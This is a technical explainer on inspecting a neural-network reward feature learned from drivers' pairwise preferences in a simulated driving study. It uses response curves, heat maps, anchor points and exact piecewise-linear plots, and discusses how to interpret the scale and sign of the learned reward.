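# Inspecting learned reward features with response curves and heat maps

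## What a learned reward feature is and why it is seen in slices

A reward function assigns a number to each situation an artificial agent can be in, with higher numbers for situations that people like better. The agent, which may be a robot or a simulated car, then picks the actions that collect the most reward. Writing such a function by hand is hard for a task like driving, where a good ride depends on many things, so researchers often learn part of it from people. They show a person two short clips of behaviour, ask which is better, and fit the reward to the answers. When the fitted reward contains a neural network with several inputs, people can't view the whole function at once, so they usually plot slices of it, varying one or two inputs while holding the others fixed.

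In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, a 2021 driving study, Katz, Maleki and colleagues fitted a separate reward to each of 15 drivers. Each reward had four parts that the researchers wrote by hand and one that a small neural network computed. They then plotted the network's output to find out what it had learned.

### States, features and weights

A state is a list of numbers that describes one moment. In the driving study it has eight entries: the sideways position, position along the road, heading and speed of each of two cars. One is the robot car, whose driving the person judges. The other is a human-driven car, which makes the same manoeuvre every time, moving from the right-hand lane to the middle one.

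A reward feature is a number computed from a state that enters the reward after multiplication by a reward weight. If a designer wrote the formula, it is a hand-coded feature. If a neural network computes it, and the network got its parameters from human choices, it is a learned feature. With φ(x) for the list of features at state x and w for the list of weights, the reward is

r(x) = w · φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …

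People judge stretches of driving, though, and not single moments. A trajectory τ is the sequence of states that an agent passes through, and its reward is the sum over those states:

Φ(τ) = φ(x₀) + φ(x₁) + … + φ(x_k), and R(τ) = w · Φ(τ)

The clips are short. In an earlier experiment with the same simulator, reported in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), the car receives five pairs of steering and acceleration values, each lasting ten time steps. Because the reward is summed over the clip, a modest feature value that persists can outweigh a high value that lasts an instant.

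Weighted sums like this are still used. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), for example, ends by fitting a single linear model to pairwise preferences.

### From choices to a reward

People are inconsistent, so the model of their answers has to be a probability. Katz and colleagues used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

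P(person prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(τ_a) − R(τ_b))))

If the two trajectories have equal reward, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward lead of 1 raises the leading trajectory's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 3 to 95%. This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952, and it is still the standard choice. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) applies it to pairs of single states and lets people call the two states equivalent.

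The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the two trajectories are equally long, adding 0.3 to a feature at every state raises both totals by the same amount and leaves every predicted choice unchanged. This matters when plotting a feature, because the choices provide information about how it rises and falls but not about its overall level.

To fit the network, the researchers need a loss, a number that gets smaller as the predictions get better. They chose cross-entropy. Let z be 1 if the person picked trajectory A and 0 if the person picked B, and let P be the predicted probability of A. The loss for one answer should be

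−z log P − (1 − z) log(1 − P)

averaged over all the answers. The published formula lacks the first minus sign, both in the preprint and in a second copy on a University of Southern California website. This is almost certainly a misprint. When the person picked A, the printed version reduces to log P, which shrinks as P falls, so training would push the model away from the person's answer. When the person picked B, the printed version is correct. A model that minimised it would learn to predict B every time, and such a model could not have produced the accuracy that the study reports. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) gives the same loss with both signs in place.

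### The four hand-coded features

The study took its hand-coded features, with small changes, from earlier work on the same simulator. The researchers set up the features so that a higher value is always better, and they allowed no negative weights. In the table, the subscript r marks the robot car and h marks the human-driven car. The variable x is sideways position, y is position along the road, θ is heading and v is speed.

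| Feature | Intended form | Where it is highest |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in lane | exp(−30m), where m is the smallest of (x_r − 0.17)², x_r² and (x_r + 0.17)² | At any of the three lane centres |
| Keeping speed | −(v_r − 1)² | At speed 1 |
| Heading | sin θ_r | At 90°, straight along the road |
| Collision avoidance | −exp(−(7(x_r − x_h)² + 3(y_r − y_h)²)) | Far from the other car |

The lane formula given here differs from the published one, which is exp(m) in both copies of the paper, without the minus sign or the 30. Taken literally, the published feature equals 1 at a lane centre and grows as the car drifts away, which would reward leaving the lane. It would also never fall below 1, although Katz and colleagues describe their hand-coded features as having an average magnitude of at most 1. *Asking Easy Questions* uses exp(−30d²), where d is the distance to the nearest lane centre. The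 same form appears in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), a doctoral thesis by one of the study's co-authors.

The minus sign is almost certainly correct. The 30 is an inference from those related works, but a good one, because the feature would hardly vary without it. Halfway between two lanes, exp(−m) is 0.99 and exp(−30m) is 0.81. One lane width beyond the outer lane centre, the two values are 0.97 and 0.42.

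Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, asked ten people 150 questions each about driving clips and fitted weights to features of these four kinds. The weights were very similar across people, except that two people seemed more tolerant of collisions. People may want much the same driving, or four features may be too few to show how their preferences differ. One response is to write more features by hand. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) added six, for a total of ten. Katz and colleagues suspected that the four features could not distinguish driving styles, so they had a network learn a fifth.

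### The learned feature

The network takes four inputs:

- x_r, the robot car's sideways position
- d, the straight-line distance between the two cars
- θ_r, the robot car's heading, where 90° is straight ahead
- v_r, the robot car's speed

Position along the road is left out because it means little by itself. It enters only through d, the distance to the other car, which is the same whether that car is ahead or behind.

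The four numbers go to a hidden layer of 100 units. Each unit multiplies every input by its own coefficient, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU: if the result is negative the unit outputs zero, and otherwise it outputs the result unchanged. Plotted against its weighted sum, a ReLU is flat up to a corner and then climbs in a straight line. The last step adds up the 100 outputs, each with a coefficient, and passes the total through the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, a smooth S-curve that runs from −1 to 1. In one line,

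φ_nn(x) = tanh(b + a₁·ReLU(u₁·x + c₁) + … + a₁₀₀·ReLU(u₁₀₀·x + c₁₀₀))

where x now stands for the four inputs and the letters a, b, c and u are parameters that training sets. There are 601 of them. Katz, Maleki and colleagues, in *FeatureLearningPrefs*, the code they released with the paper, write the network the same way, as a ReLU layer followed by a tanh layer.

The ReLU and tanh functions both affect the shape of any plot. Along a straight line through the input space, each ReLU can add at most one corner, so the output before the tanh is made of straight segments. The tanh then bends these segments and flattens the extremes. Because tanh(1) is 0.76 and tanh(3) is 0.995, large differences in the value before the tanh can nearly disappear near the top and bottom of the scale. The researchers chose tanh to keep the learned feature about as large as the hand-coded ones. They also tried more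 than one learned feature and found the extra ones redundant.

### What the drivers did and how well the feature predicted them

The 15 participants, all with a driving licence, each answered 100 active queries. A query is a pair of trajectories, and "active" means that the program picks each pair based on the person's earlier answers. Katz and colleagues took two weight vectors that were far apart but both plausible given the answers so far, and showed the person a trajectory optimised for each. The more common method, picking the pair whose answer would be most informative, can produce absurd choices. In one such pair, the car either crashed repeatedly into the other vehicle or left the road and drove backwards. The clips made with Katz and colleagues' method look like driving, but this also means that the network saw few strange states in training.

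The researchers trained each person's network on that person's first 70 answers and used the other 30 to choose among repeated training runs. Seventy choices between two options are very little evidence for fitting 601 parameters. For the test, everyone answered the same 75 standard queries, whose trajectories the researchers had optimised for random weights on the hand-coded features.

Adding the learned feature raised the share of test choices that the reward predicted correctly for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception, user 3, already had the highest accuracy with the hand-coded features alone, so there was less left to learn. Such consistent gains are hard to attribute to chance. The small ones mean little individually, since 2% of 75 questions is only one or two, while 21% is about sixteen. Every test trajectory was the best one under some hand-coded reward, so the result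 covers only fairly orderly driving.

Accuracy also doesn't show what the network computes. Two features could predict the same 75 answers but give different values for a car that faces sideways in the middle lane. Finding out what the feature does there requires looking at its values.

### Why look at slices

The hand-coded features are easy to show in full. Lane keeping, speed and heading each depend on one input, so a single curve is enough for each. Collision avoidance depends on two differences in position, so it fits on one heat map. Some learned rewards are just as easy to show. *MAVRL* (2026) displays rewards learned on a 10-by-10 grid, which fits in a small picture.

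Suppose we try 50 values of each of a feature's four inputs, which for heading is about one value every seven degrees. The full table has 50 × 50 × 50 × 50 = 6,250,000 cells. A laptop can fill it in seconds because the network is small, but each plot shows only a small part of it. A curve against one input shows 50 cells, so it would take 125,000 curves to show them all. A coloured map over two inputs shows 2,500 cells, or 0.04% of the table.

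A slice is the part of a function that appears when one or two inputs vary and all the others stay fixed. The values at which the others stay are the anchor point. A one-dimensional slice, drawn as a plot of the output against the varying input, is a response curve. For one of their curves Katz and colleagues put the car in the centre lane, 0.5 from the other car and at 80% of top speed, and turned it through a full circle. If f is the learned feature, with its inputs in the order listed earlier, the curve is

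g(θ) = f(0, 0.5, θ, 0.8)

and the anchor point is the three numbers 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Change any of them and the result is a different curve from the same network.

A heat map is the two-dimensional version of a response curve. Two quantities vary, one along each axis, and colour shows the output. The quantities don't have to be network inputs. Katz and colleagues drew heat maps over the position of the human-driven car, which the network receives only as the distance d. The meaning of the colours also varies. In the viewer that comes with Katz and colleagues' code, brighter regions have higher feature values. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, plotted a driving reward with warm colours for low reward.

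That second map is also a useful contrast because its pattern does not depend on speed. Siebinga and colleagues plotted a hand-coded driving reward over position on the road and left out the speed term because it does not depend on position. The reward is a sum of separate terms, so a change of speed would raise or lower the whole map by the same amount. Likewise, the hand-coded heading feature is a sine curve whatever the car's speed or lane.

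The learned feature's response to one input can depend on the values of the others. Each ReLU has its corner where a weighted sum of all four inputs crosses zero, so changing the speed at the anchor point can move the corner to a different heading. A peak in the heading curve at 80% of top speed may be lower, shifted or absent at 40%.

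## Choosing which inputs to vary and where to hold the rest

Anyone who draws a slice has to decide which inputs vary, over what range, and where the others stay. These decisions affect the picture as much as the network does. The procedure has seven steps:

1. List the network's inputs, in the order and units of the training data. For the driving feature these are x_r, d, θ_r and v_r.
2. Choose one or two inputs to vary.
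3. Choose an anchor point for the others.
4. Set a range for each varying input and a grid, meaning the values to try within that range.
5. Evaluate the network at every grid value, with the anchor values filled in for the other inputs.
6. Plot the outputs.
7. Write every held value beside the plot.

Statisticians often call a response curve a ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") curve. *midr* (2025) holds the other inputs at their values in an observed case and varies the chosen input from its minimum to its maximum.

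Without the last step, nobody can reproduce the curve or tell which of many heading curves it is. The caption should also identify the network. Katz and colleagues stored each driver's network in its own file, so a full caption might read "driver 1, output after tanh, heading from 0° to 360° in 100 steps, x_r = 0, d = 0.5, v_r = 0.8".

### Inputs, range and grid

With four inputs, there is no need to choose among them because all four response curves fit on one page. For models with more inputs, Hurley, O'Connell and Domijan (2021), in *Interactive slice visualization for exploring machine learning models*, recommend picking the ones that matter most for the model's predictions. For choosing pairs, they suggest the H-statistic, which measures how strongly two inputs interact. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026), which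 applies response curves to a model of molecular abundances, notes that one curve fully describes a one-input function and is a good guide to a two-input function near the anchor, but is much less useful when there are many inputs.

The range can cover everything that is physically possible or only what the data cover. By default, the *partial_dependence* function in scikit-learn, a Python library, runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the data in 100 steps, but the user can supply other values. Most cars in the driving clips point roughly along the road, so this default would probably give a narrow plot around 90°. Katz and colleagues instead turned the car through a full circle. The wider plot includes headings that were rare in the training data, where the network's output is less reliable.

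The network receives heading as a plain number, so −90° and 270° are different inputs even though they are the same direction, and nothing in the network's formula makes their outputs agree. A curve plotted from −180° to 180° therefore matches one plotted from 0° to 360° between 0° and 180°, but the two may differ for all other headings. The right range is the one the simulator used in training.

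### All pairs through one point

A heat map shows one pair of inputs, and the driving feature's four inputs make six pairs. *HyperSlice* (van Wijk and van Liere, 1993) proposed showing all the pairs in a square matrix of panels, with one row and one column for each input. The panels on the diagonal are response curves, and every other panel is a heat map of its column's input against its row's input. Every panel is centred on the same anchor point. For the driving feature, the matrix has four response curves and twelve heat maps, because each pair appears twice, with the axes swapped.

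Because the panels share an anchor, the output at the centre of every panel is the same, and the horizontal line through the centre of a heat map has the same values as the response curve in that column. If any of these values don't match, there is a bug, perhaps a held value that someone changed in one panel but not in another.

With n inputs and s values per axis, the heat maps need s² × n(n − 1)/2 evaluations. For four inputs and 50 values, that is 2,500 × 6 = 15,000. If the anchor values are on the grid, the curves need no extra evaluations because they are the centre lines of the maps. One pass through the driving network takes about 500 multiplications, so a laptop can compute the whole matrix in well under a second. Ten inputs would need 112,500 evaluations, which is still fast, but would produce 45 maps, which is a lot to look at.

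The user can move the anchor by dragging any panel. For example, dragging the speed curve changes the held speed, and HyperSlice redraws the map of position against heading at the new speed. If the pattern in the map changes, that pattern depends on speed. HyperSlice can also draw the steepest upward path from the anchor to the nearest maximum. If a small drag makes the path end at a different maximum, the anchor lies between two peaks.

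Van Wijk and van Liere argue that users are unlikely to overlook important relations, because all the inputs appear together in various combinations. This is too optimistic. On a grid of 50 values per input, the six planes through one anchor contain 14,603 different cells out of 6,250,000, or 0.23%. Some functions are also invisible in every panel. Suppose a function of three inputs is

f(p, q, r) = (p − p₀)(q − q₀)(r − r₀)

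and the anchor is (p₀, q₀, r₀). Every panel holds at least one input at its anchor value, so one of the factors is zero and the whole matrix is blank. Away from the panels the function can be as large as we like.

There is a cheap check for this. Chen and Liao (2019), in *ANOVA Gaussian process modeling for high-dimensional stochastic computational models*, build fast approximations of slow physical simulations with a formula called the anchored decomposition. It writes a function exactly as a sum of terms, which come from the function's values on the lines, planes and higher-dimensional slices through an anchor. If we keep only the lines and planes, the estimate for four inputs works out as

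estimate = (sum of the 6 pair values) − 2 × (sum of the 4 single values) + 3 × (value at the anchor)

Each pair value for a state is the network's output with two inputs set to that state's values and the other two left at the anchor. Each single value is the output with only one input set to the state's value. If the estimate is close to the network's output at a few dozen recorded states, the curves and maps capture the function at those states. If it is far off, three or four inputs interact in a way that no panel shows.

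### Where to put the anchor

Hurley and colleagues give an example of how much the anchor matters. They fitted a model that predicts ozone levels from wind and solar radiation, and plotted ozone against wind. Ozone depended clearly on wind when radiation was held at 250, less at 150, and less still at 50. Someone who saw only the curve for 50 might conclude that wind hardly affects ozone.

*High-Dimensional Dynamic Stochastic Model Representation* (2022) notes that the easiest anchor is a random point. This is acceptable for the anchored decomposition, which is exact for any anchor if all its terms are kept. But for the driving feature, a random point may well be a car facing sideways between two lanes, which makes it a poor anchor for studying ordinary driving.

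A typical state is more useful, and the obvious candidate is the mean of each input. Chen and Liao use the mean in all their experiments. They mention that a point whose output is close to the average output is also a good choice, but finding one is hard when each simulation is slow. With a small network, it is easy to compute the output at every recorded state and pick the state whose output is closest to the average. Laa, Aumann and colleagues (2022), in *New and simplified manual controls for projection and slice tours*, start a slice at the middle of the data and then shift its centre along one variable, first to one side and then back through the middle to the other. This shows how quickly the picture changes away from the middle.

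A mean may not be a realistic state. If the robot car spends half its time at 0, the centre of the middle lane, and half at 0.17, the centre of the next one, its mean position is 0.085. That puts the anchor on the line between the lanes, where the car is only when it changes lane. An observed state avoids this problem because the simulator produced it. Condvis2, an R package by Hurley and colleagues, starts from a typical observation, the medoid, which has the smallest total distance to all the others.

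One typical state may not be enough if the driving falls into distinct situations, such as following the other car and passing it. A clustering program can sort the recorded states into groups and supply one anchor for each. The k-means method uses the average of each group, which can again be unrealistic, while k-medoids uses an actual state from the group. One plot can also show the curves from many anchors.

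The anchor can also be a state where two models disagree. Condvis2 ranks the observations by the largest difference between any two models' predictions and shows the user the top ones in turn. Katz and colleagues trained each driver's network several times, so the natural comparison is between runs that predicted that driver's answers about equally well. The first adjustment this comparison needs is to subtract each feature's average over the recorded states, because human choices don't fix a feature's overall level. The second is to multiply each feature by its weight, because the reward contains that product. Without these adjustments, two runs that predict exactly the same choices can seem to disagree.

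Condvis2 can also visit the observations that a model predicts worst. With a learned reward, a single state has no correct value to check against, because the labels compare pairs of clips. The nearest equivalent is to find a query that the model got wrong and take anchors from the states in that query's two clips.

Anchors of these last two kinds are good for finding problems, but they are unusual by construction, so a curve drawn at one of them describes the feature's normal behaviour poorly. The medoid is a better starting point for that.

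### Showing the data near a slice

A response curve looks equally solid where there are thousands of observations and where there are none. Condvis2 therefore draws nearby observations on top of the slice and fades them with distance. Each observation gets a similarity score

s = max(0, 1 − D/σ)

where D is its distance from the anchor, counting only the held inputs, and σ is a threshold that the user sets with a slider. An observation that matches the anchor exactly has a score of 1 and appears in full colour. At a distance of σ or more the score is 0 and the observation disappears. Faded points are hard to see on a heat map, so there the program shrinks them instead.

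By default, D is the largest difference in any one held input, measured in standard deviations of that input, and σ is 1. An observation is then visible only if every held input is within one standard deviation of the anchor. For example, the heading curve holds x_r = 0, d = 0.5 and v_r = 0.8. If the standard deviations of these inputs are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, a recorded state with x_r = 0.02, d = 0.65 and v_r = 0.75 differs from the anchor by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.25 standard deviations. D and the score are therefore both 0.5, and the state appears half faded. A state in the next lane, at x_r = 0.17, is 1.7 standard deviations away and doesn't appear.

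In condvis2, the height of each point is the observed response. States in a driving clip have no observed reward, so for a learned feature we can only mark where they fall along the axis, for instance with a row of faded ticks under the curve.

Hurley and colleagues counted the observations visible in such slices. They used four datasets, each with 2,000 rows and 15 numeric variables, and 30 anchors for each method. The table gives the average count per slice.

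| Data | Random observations as anchors | k-means centres | k-medoids centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decathlon results | 8.2 | 23.3 | 22.4 |
| Ames housing data | 16.0 | 33.6 | 25.4 |
| Simulated normal | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Simulated uniform | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The 1.0 for normal data is the anchor observation alone, with no others nearby. Real data are more clustered, so their slices contain more observations, especially when anchored at cluster centres rather than at random observations. Even the highest figure in the table is less than 2% of the rows in its dataset.

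The driving feature is an easier case because a heading curve holds only three inputs. Two independent draws from a normal distribution are within one standard deviation of each other 52% of the time. If that counts as a match, 14 held inputs all match about 0.01% of the time, or in 0.2 rows out of 2,000, and three all match 14% of the time. These rates are only a rough guide because driving data are neither normal nor independent. Consecutive states in a clip are also nearly identical, so hundreds of ticks under a curve may come from only a handful of clips.

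Hurley and colleagues found condvis2 usable with up to about 30 inputs. With more, they suggest fixing the less important ones and hiding them. The similarity score doesn't include the hidden inputs, but they still affect the model's output, so an observation shown in full colour may have very different values for them. The caption should also give the values at which the hidden inputs are fixed.

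### When one input depends on another

Holding the other inputs fixed makes sense only if they can stay fixed. *Ceteris-paribus Profiles*, a textbook chapter, warns that if inputs are correlated, a change in one implies a change in another. In the driving feature the link is exact, because the program computes d from the positions of the two cars:

d = √((x_r − x_h)² + (y_r − y_h)²)

If x_r changes and d doesn't, the other car must have moved.

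Suppose the other car is in the middle lane, at x_h = 0, and 0.2 ahead of the robot car. The robot car starts directly behind it, at x_r = 0, so d is 0.2. The robot car then moves sideways.

| x_r | Gap along the road that keeps d at 0.2 | Value of d if the other car stays put |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.10 | 0.173 | 0.224 |
| 0.17 | 0.105 | 0.262 |
| 0.25 | none | 0.320 |

By the time the robot car reaches the centre of the next lane, the other car has lost almost half its lead. At 0.25, near the edge of the road, the sideways gap alone is more than 0.2, so no position in the middle lane is close enough. The network still returns a number there, and the curve continues with no visible sign of a problem.

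The other car could instead move sideways to keep the distance constant, but in this study it is always in or between the middle and right-hand lanes. A robot car in the centre of the left-hand lane is therefore always at least one lane width (0.17) away from it. The distortion is smaller when the cars are far apart. With d held at 0.5, moving over by one lane reduces the gap along the road only from 0.5 to 0.47.

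Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, illustrate the general problem with population, GDP and GDP per capita. Nobody can change one of these and keep the other two. Their remedy is to recompute the dependent inputs as the chosen input varies. For the two cars above, this means plotting

h(x_r) = f(x_r, √(x_r² + 0.2²), θ_r, v_r)

instead of f(x_r, 0.2, θ_r, v_r).

Curves of these two kinds can slope in opposite directions. In a simulation by Loftus and colleagues, parents' income P determines school funding, F = 2P³, and both determine graduates' salaries, S = F − P², apart from random noise. If funding stays fixed, salaries fall as parents' income rises. If funding follows income, salaries are 2P³ − P², which rises once P is above 1/3.

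Both curves are correct. The one with d fixed shows how the network uses the input x_r, while the one with d recomputed shows how the feature changes when the car moves sideways, which is usually what people want to know. The heat maps that Katz and colleagues drew over the other car's position don't require this choice, because each point on the map is a position, which determines d.

### Drawing a curve exactly

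A grid can miss what happens between its values. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, show this for a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. They varied the distance to another aircraft and plotted the network's advice. The sampled plot showed "weak left" throughout one range of distances, but an exact plot revealed a region of "strong left" within that range.

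The exact plot is possible because each first-layer ReLU adds at most one corner along a straight line, at the point where its weighted sum crosses zero. If the sum is A at the start of the line and B at the end, that point lies at the fraction

α = A/(A − B)

of the way along. There is a bend within the plot only if α is between 0 and 1. In a toy example from the same paper, a loan applicant goes from age 20 and an income of $30,000 to age 30 and $50,000. One unit computes −1.7 × age + income in thousands + 3, which is −1 at the start and 2 at the end. So α is 1/3, and the bend comes at age 23 years and four months and an income of about $36,667.

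For the driving feature's heading curve, we can solve directly for the heading at which each hidden unit has its corner:

θ* = −(c + u_x x_r + u_d d + u_v v_r)/u_θ

Each u is the unit's coefficient for one of the four inputs, and c is its constant. We discard any corners outside the plotted range and sort the rest. We then compute the value before the tanh at each corner and at the two end points, join these values with straight lines, and apply the tanh to the result.

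With 100 hidden units there are at most 100 bends, so the exact curve needs at most 102 evaluations, one at each bend and end point. This is about as many as scikit-learn's default grid uses. These evaluations also give the curve's exact highest and lowest values, because a line made of straight segments reaches them at bends or end points. The tanh doesn't change where they occur, since it always increases.

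The formula for θ* also gives how far each corner moves when the anchor changes. If the held speed rises by 0.1, a unit's corner moves by −0.1 × u_v/u_θ. This ratio differs between units, so some corners move a lot, some hardly move, and some leave the plot.

Deeper networks can have many more bends, but Sotoudeh and Thakur report that their method often takes only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. A bigger restriction is that the line must be straight. When d is recomputed as x_r varies, the path through the input space is curved, and so are the pieces between the bends. The highest point may then lie between bends, and a fine grid is the practical way to look for it.

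## Reading the heading and speed curves

Katz and colleagues plotted the learned feature against heading and against speed. Each input also has its own hand-coded feature, so each learned curve has a known curve to compare it with.

### User 1's heading curve

User 1's curve is the full-circle one with x_r = 0, d = 0.5 and v_r = 0.8. Katz and colleagues drew it on the same axes as the hand-coded sin θ. To read the plot, we need to know which way each heading points. Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018), in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, used a closely related simulator, in which a car with speed v and heading θ moves like this:

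sideways velocity = v cos θ, velocity along the road = v sin θ

The car moves right at a heading of 0°, straight along the road at 90°, left at 180° and back down the road at 270°. A heading slightly below 90° therefore means the car is veering right.

The hand-coded feature is 1 at 90°, 0 at 0° and 180°, and −1 at 270°. Its peak is broad, with values of 0.98 at 80° and 0.87 at 60°, so small errors in heading barely lower the feature. Farther from the peak, almost any turn towards 90° raises it. For example, the feature rises when a car facing backward turns sideways, and rises again when the car turns from sideways to straight.

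The learned feature has a sharp peak around 90° and then quickly falls to its minimum. Katz and colleagues point out that, unlike the sine, it doesn't penalise facing backward more than facing left or right. This shape rewards a car for pointing almost exactly along the road but gives the same reward for all large errors, so a partial correction doesn't increase the reward when the car is well off course.

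The difference is largest near 90°. With a weight of 0.6 on the sine, a car at 80° loses 0.6 × 0.015 = 0.009 in reward per state compared with a car at 90°. If the learned feature drops by 0.3 over the same ten degrees and has a weight of only 0.1, the loss is 0.03, more than three times as much. A car has to point away from 90° to change lanes, so a narrow peak also lowers the reward during lane changes.

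The flat part of the curve is weaker evidence than the peak, because few training clips show a car facing sideways or backward.

### The curves for all 15 drivers

Katz and colleagues drew the same heading curve for every driver. They also drew a speed curve for each, with the car in the centre lane, 0.5 from the other car and pointing straight ahead.

Most of the heading curves favour driving straight, some less clearly than others. For some drivers, the learned feature is higher for turning right. The hand-coded feature cannot show this preference because it gives the same value to veering right and veering left by the same amount (sin 60° = sin 120°). The preference may come from the scenario, in which the other car always moves from the right-hand lane into the middle one, so steering right may have been a good way around it. The network's only information about that car is its distance,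 so a preference for passing on one side could appear in the response to heading. Repeated training runs would need to produce the same difference before it could be attributed to the driver.

The speed axis runs from −1 to 1, where negative speeds mean reversing. Most drivers' curves are negative at those speeds, and some dip more than others. User 13 chose many clips in which the car moved backward, so a shallow dip for that driver would not be surprising.

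Reversing is not the same as facing backward, although the car can move identically in both cases. By the equations above, a car at heading 90° and speed −0.5 moves down the road exactly as a car at heading 270° and speed 0.5 does. The hand-coded features separate the two:

| | Heading feature | Speed feature |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing: θ = 90°, v = −0.5 | 1 | −2.25 |
| Facing backward: θ = 270°, v = 0.5 | −1 | −0.25 |

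The learned feature can give different values to reversing and facing backward. Of the two, the speed curve covers only reversing because it holds the heading at 90°, and the heading curve covers only facing backward because it holds the speed at 0.8.

The hand-coded speed feature, −(v − 1)², measures what Bıyık describes as deviation from the maximum allowed speed. It is 0 at speed 1, −0.04 at 0.8, −1 at a standstill and −4 at full reverse. The study's plot runs from −1 to 1 vertically, so this curve would drop below the panel as soon as the car began to reverse. The tanh keeps the learned feature above −1, so its curve has to flatten somewhere, even if the driver strongly dislikes reversing.

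The two features also have different slopes. The hand-coded one is steepest in reverse and levels off near top speed, so its values at 0.9 and 1 are nearly the same. A learned curve that jumped from low to high around speed 0 and then stayed flat would reward going forward but not going fast. One that peaked at 0.7 would reward that speed more than top speed, which the hand-coded feature cannot do at any positive weight.

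### What the height of a curve means

These plots are useful for comparing points on the same curve. A negative value is not a penalty in itself, because the drivers' choices don't determine the feature's overall level. A curve that runs from −0.6 in reverse to 0.2 at full speed predicts the same choices as one that runs from −0.1 to 0.7, because full speed is worth 0.8 more than reverse in both.

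This is true only if the clips are equally long. If one clip had 50 states and the other 40, a constant of 0.3 with a weight of 0.5 would add 7.5 to the longer clip and 6 to the shorter one. This difference of 1.5 would turn an even choice into an 82% preference for the longer clip.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) notes that the same limit applies to reward models for text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that people should judge such a model by its accuracy on new comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, rather than treat its raw score as an absolute measure of value.

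If we double the learned feature and halve its weight, the reward stays the same. The height of a feature curve therefore has no fixed meaning until we multiply it by the weight.

Doubling the whole reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, which is why *Rewarding DINO* (2026), a study of reward models for robots, treats the absolute scale of rewards as generally meaningless. But it also doubles the difference in reward between any two clips, which makes the predicted choices more one-sided. If a driver picks the higher-reward clip 73% of the time and the original reward predicts exactly that, the doubled reward predicts 88% and fits the answers worse.

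Noisy answers therefore carry information about scale that perfectly consistent answers would not. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies the general question of which changes to a reward leave a given type of data unchanged. If two rewards differ only by such a change, we can't distinguish them with any amount of that data.

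The reward's scale is informative only if we assume a fixed level of noise. *Asking Easy Questions* mentions an optional parameter β that multiplies every reward in the choice formula and sets how noisy the answers are. If training also fits β, doubling β and halving the reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the answers can't determine the scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a similar result for a model that learns both an average reward and a spread around it.

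Katz and colleagues left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1 for everyone. This affects comparisons between drivers. If two drivers have the same taste but one answers carefully and the other often slips, the model fits a larger reward to the careful driver, because it has no separate setting for carelessness. The careful driver's weighted curve will be taller even though both want the same ride.

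A fairer comparison uses ratios within each driver's own reward, such as the change in the learned feature between two headings divided by the change in the weighted sine. Another option is to fit a scaling factor, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) did when comparing two theories of how people choose between clips. It fitted a separate factor for each theory before measuring how well they predicted 1,812 human choices, so that neither theory gained an advantage from the size of its rewards.

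### The sign of the weight

A peak attracts the car only if the feature's weight is positive. With a negative weight, the car avoids the peak and heads for the valleys. For example, *Asking Easy Questions* uses the speed feature (v − 1)², which is lowest at the target speed. The weights in that study can have either sign, and a negative weight makes this feature's contribution to the reward highest at the target speed.

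Katz and colleagues read higher values of the learned feature as better, on the grounds that the reward weights are positive. The sign of the learned feature's weight is worth checking in the saved model, because they initialized the weight randomly and trained it along with the network, and the paper describes no step that would keep it positive.

The answers alone don't determine the sign of the feature. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of the network's last-layer coefficients and constant turns the curve upside down. If the feature's weight also changes sign, the reward stays the same. One training run could give a peak at 90° with a weight of 0.4 and another a valley at 90° with a weight of −0.4, and both would reward driving straight.

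The viewer that Katz and colleagues released with their code takes only the network as input and shows feature values, so the weight has to come from elsewhere. Multiplying the curve by the weight before plotting corrects both its sign and its scale.

### Adding the features before reading the curve

The car's reward is the sum of all the weighted features, so a trend in the learned feature may not appear in the total. Katz and colleagues say that, for the drivers whose learned feature favours turning right, the hand-coded heading feature has enough weight to cancel the trend.

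Only two of the five features vary along a heading curve, because the hand-coded features for lane, speed and collisions don't depend on heading. The total is

reward(θ) = w_heading × sin θ + w_learned × φ_nn(θ) + constant

Here is an example with invented numbers. The heading weight is 0.6, and the learned feature is 0.3 at 90° and 0.8 at 60°. On its own, the learned curve clearly favours veering right. Turning from 90° to 60° lowers the weighted sine by 0.6 × (1 − 0.866) = 0.080 and raises the weighted learned feature by 0.5 × w_learned. Turning right wins only if

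w_learned > 0.080 / 0.5 ≈ 0.16

Comparing two headings can mislead, however, because the best heading may lie between them. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the learned feature rises in a straight line from 0.3 at 90° to 0.8 at 60°.

| Learned weight | Reward at 90° | Reward at 60° | Best heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.630 | 0.600 | 81° |
| 0.16 | 0.648 | 0.648 | 75° |
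| 0.30 | 0.690 | 0.760 | 61° |

With a learned weight of 0.10, straight ahead scores higher than 60°, but the best heading is still 9° to the right of straight ahead. The sine is flat at its top, so near 90° it has almost no slope to offset that of the learned feature. If the learned curve slopes at 90°, the sine can reduce the tilt but can't remove it. The claim that the sine cancels the trend is therefore safest when limited to large turns.

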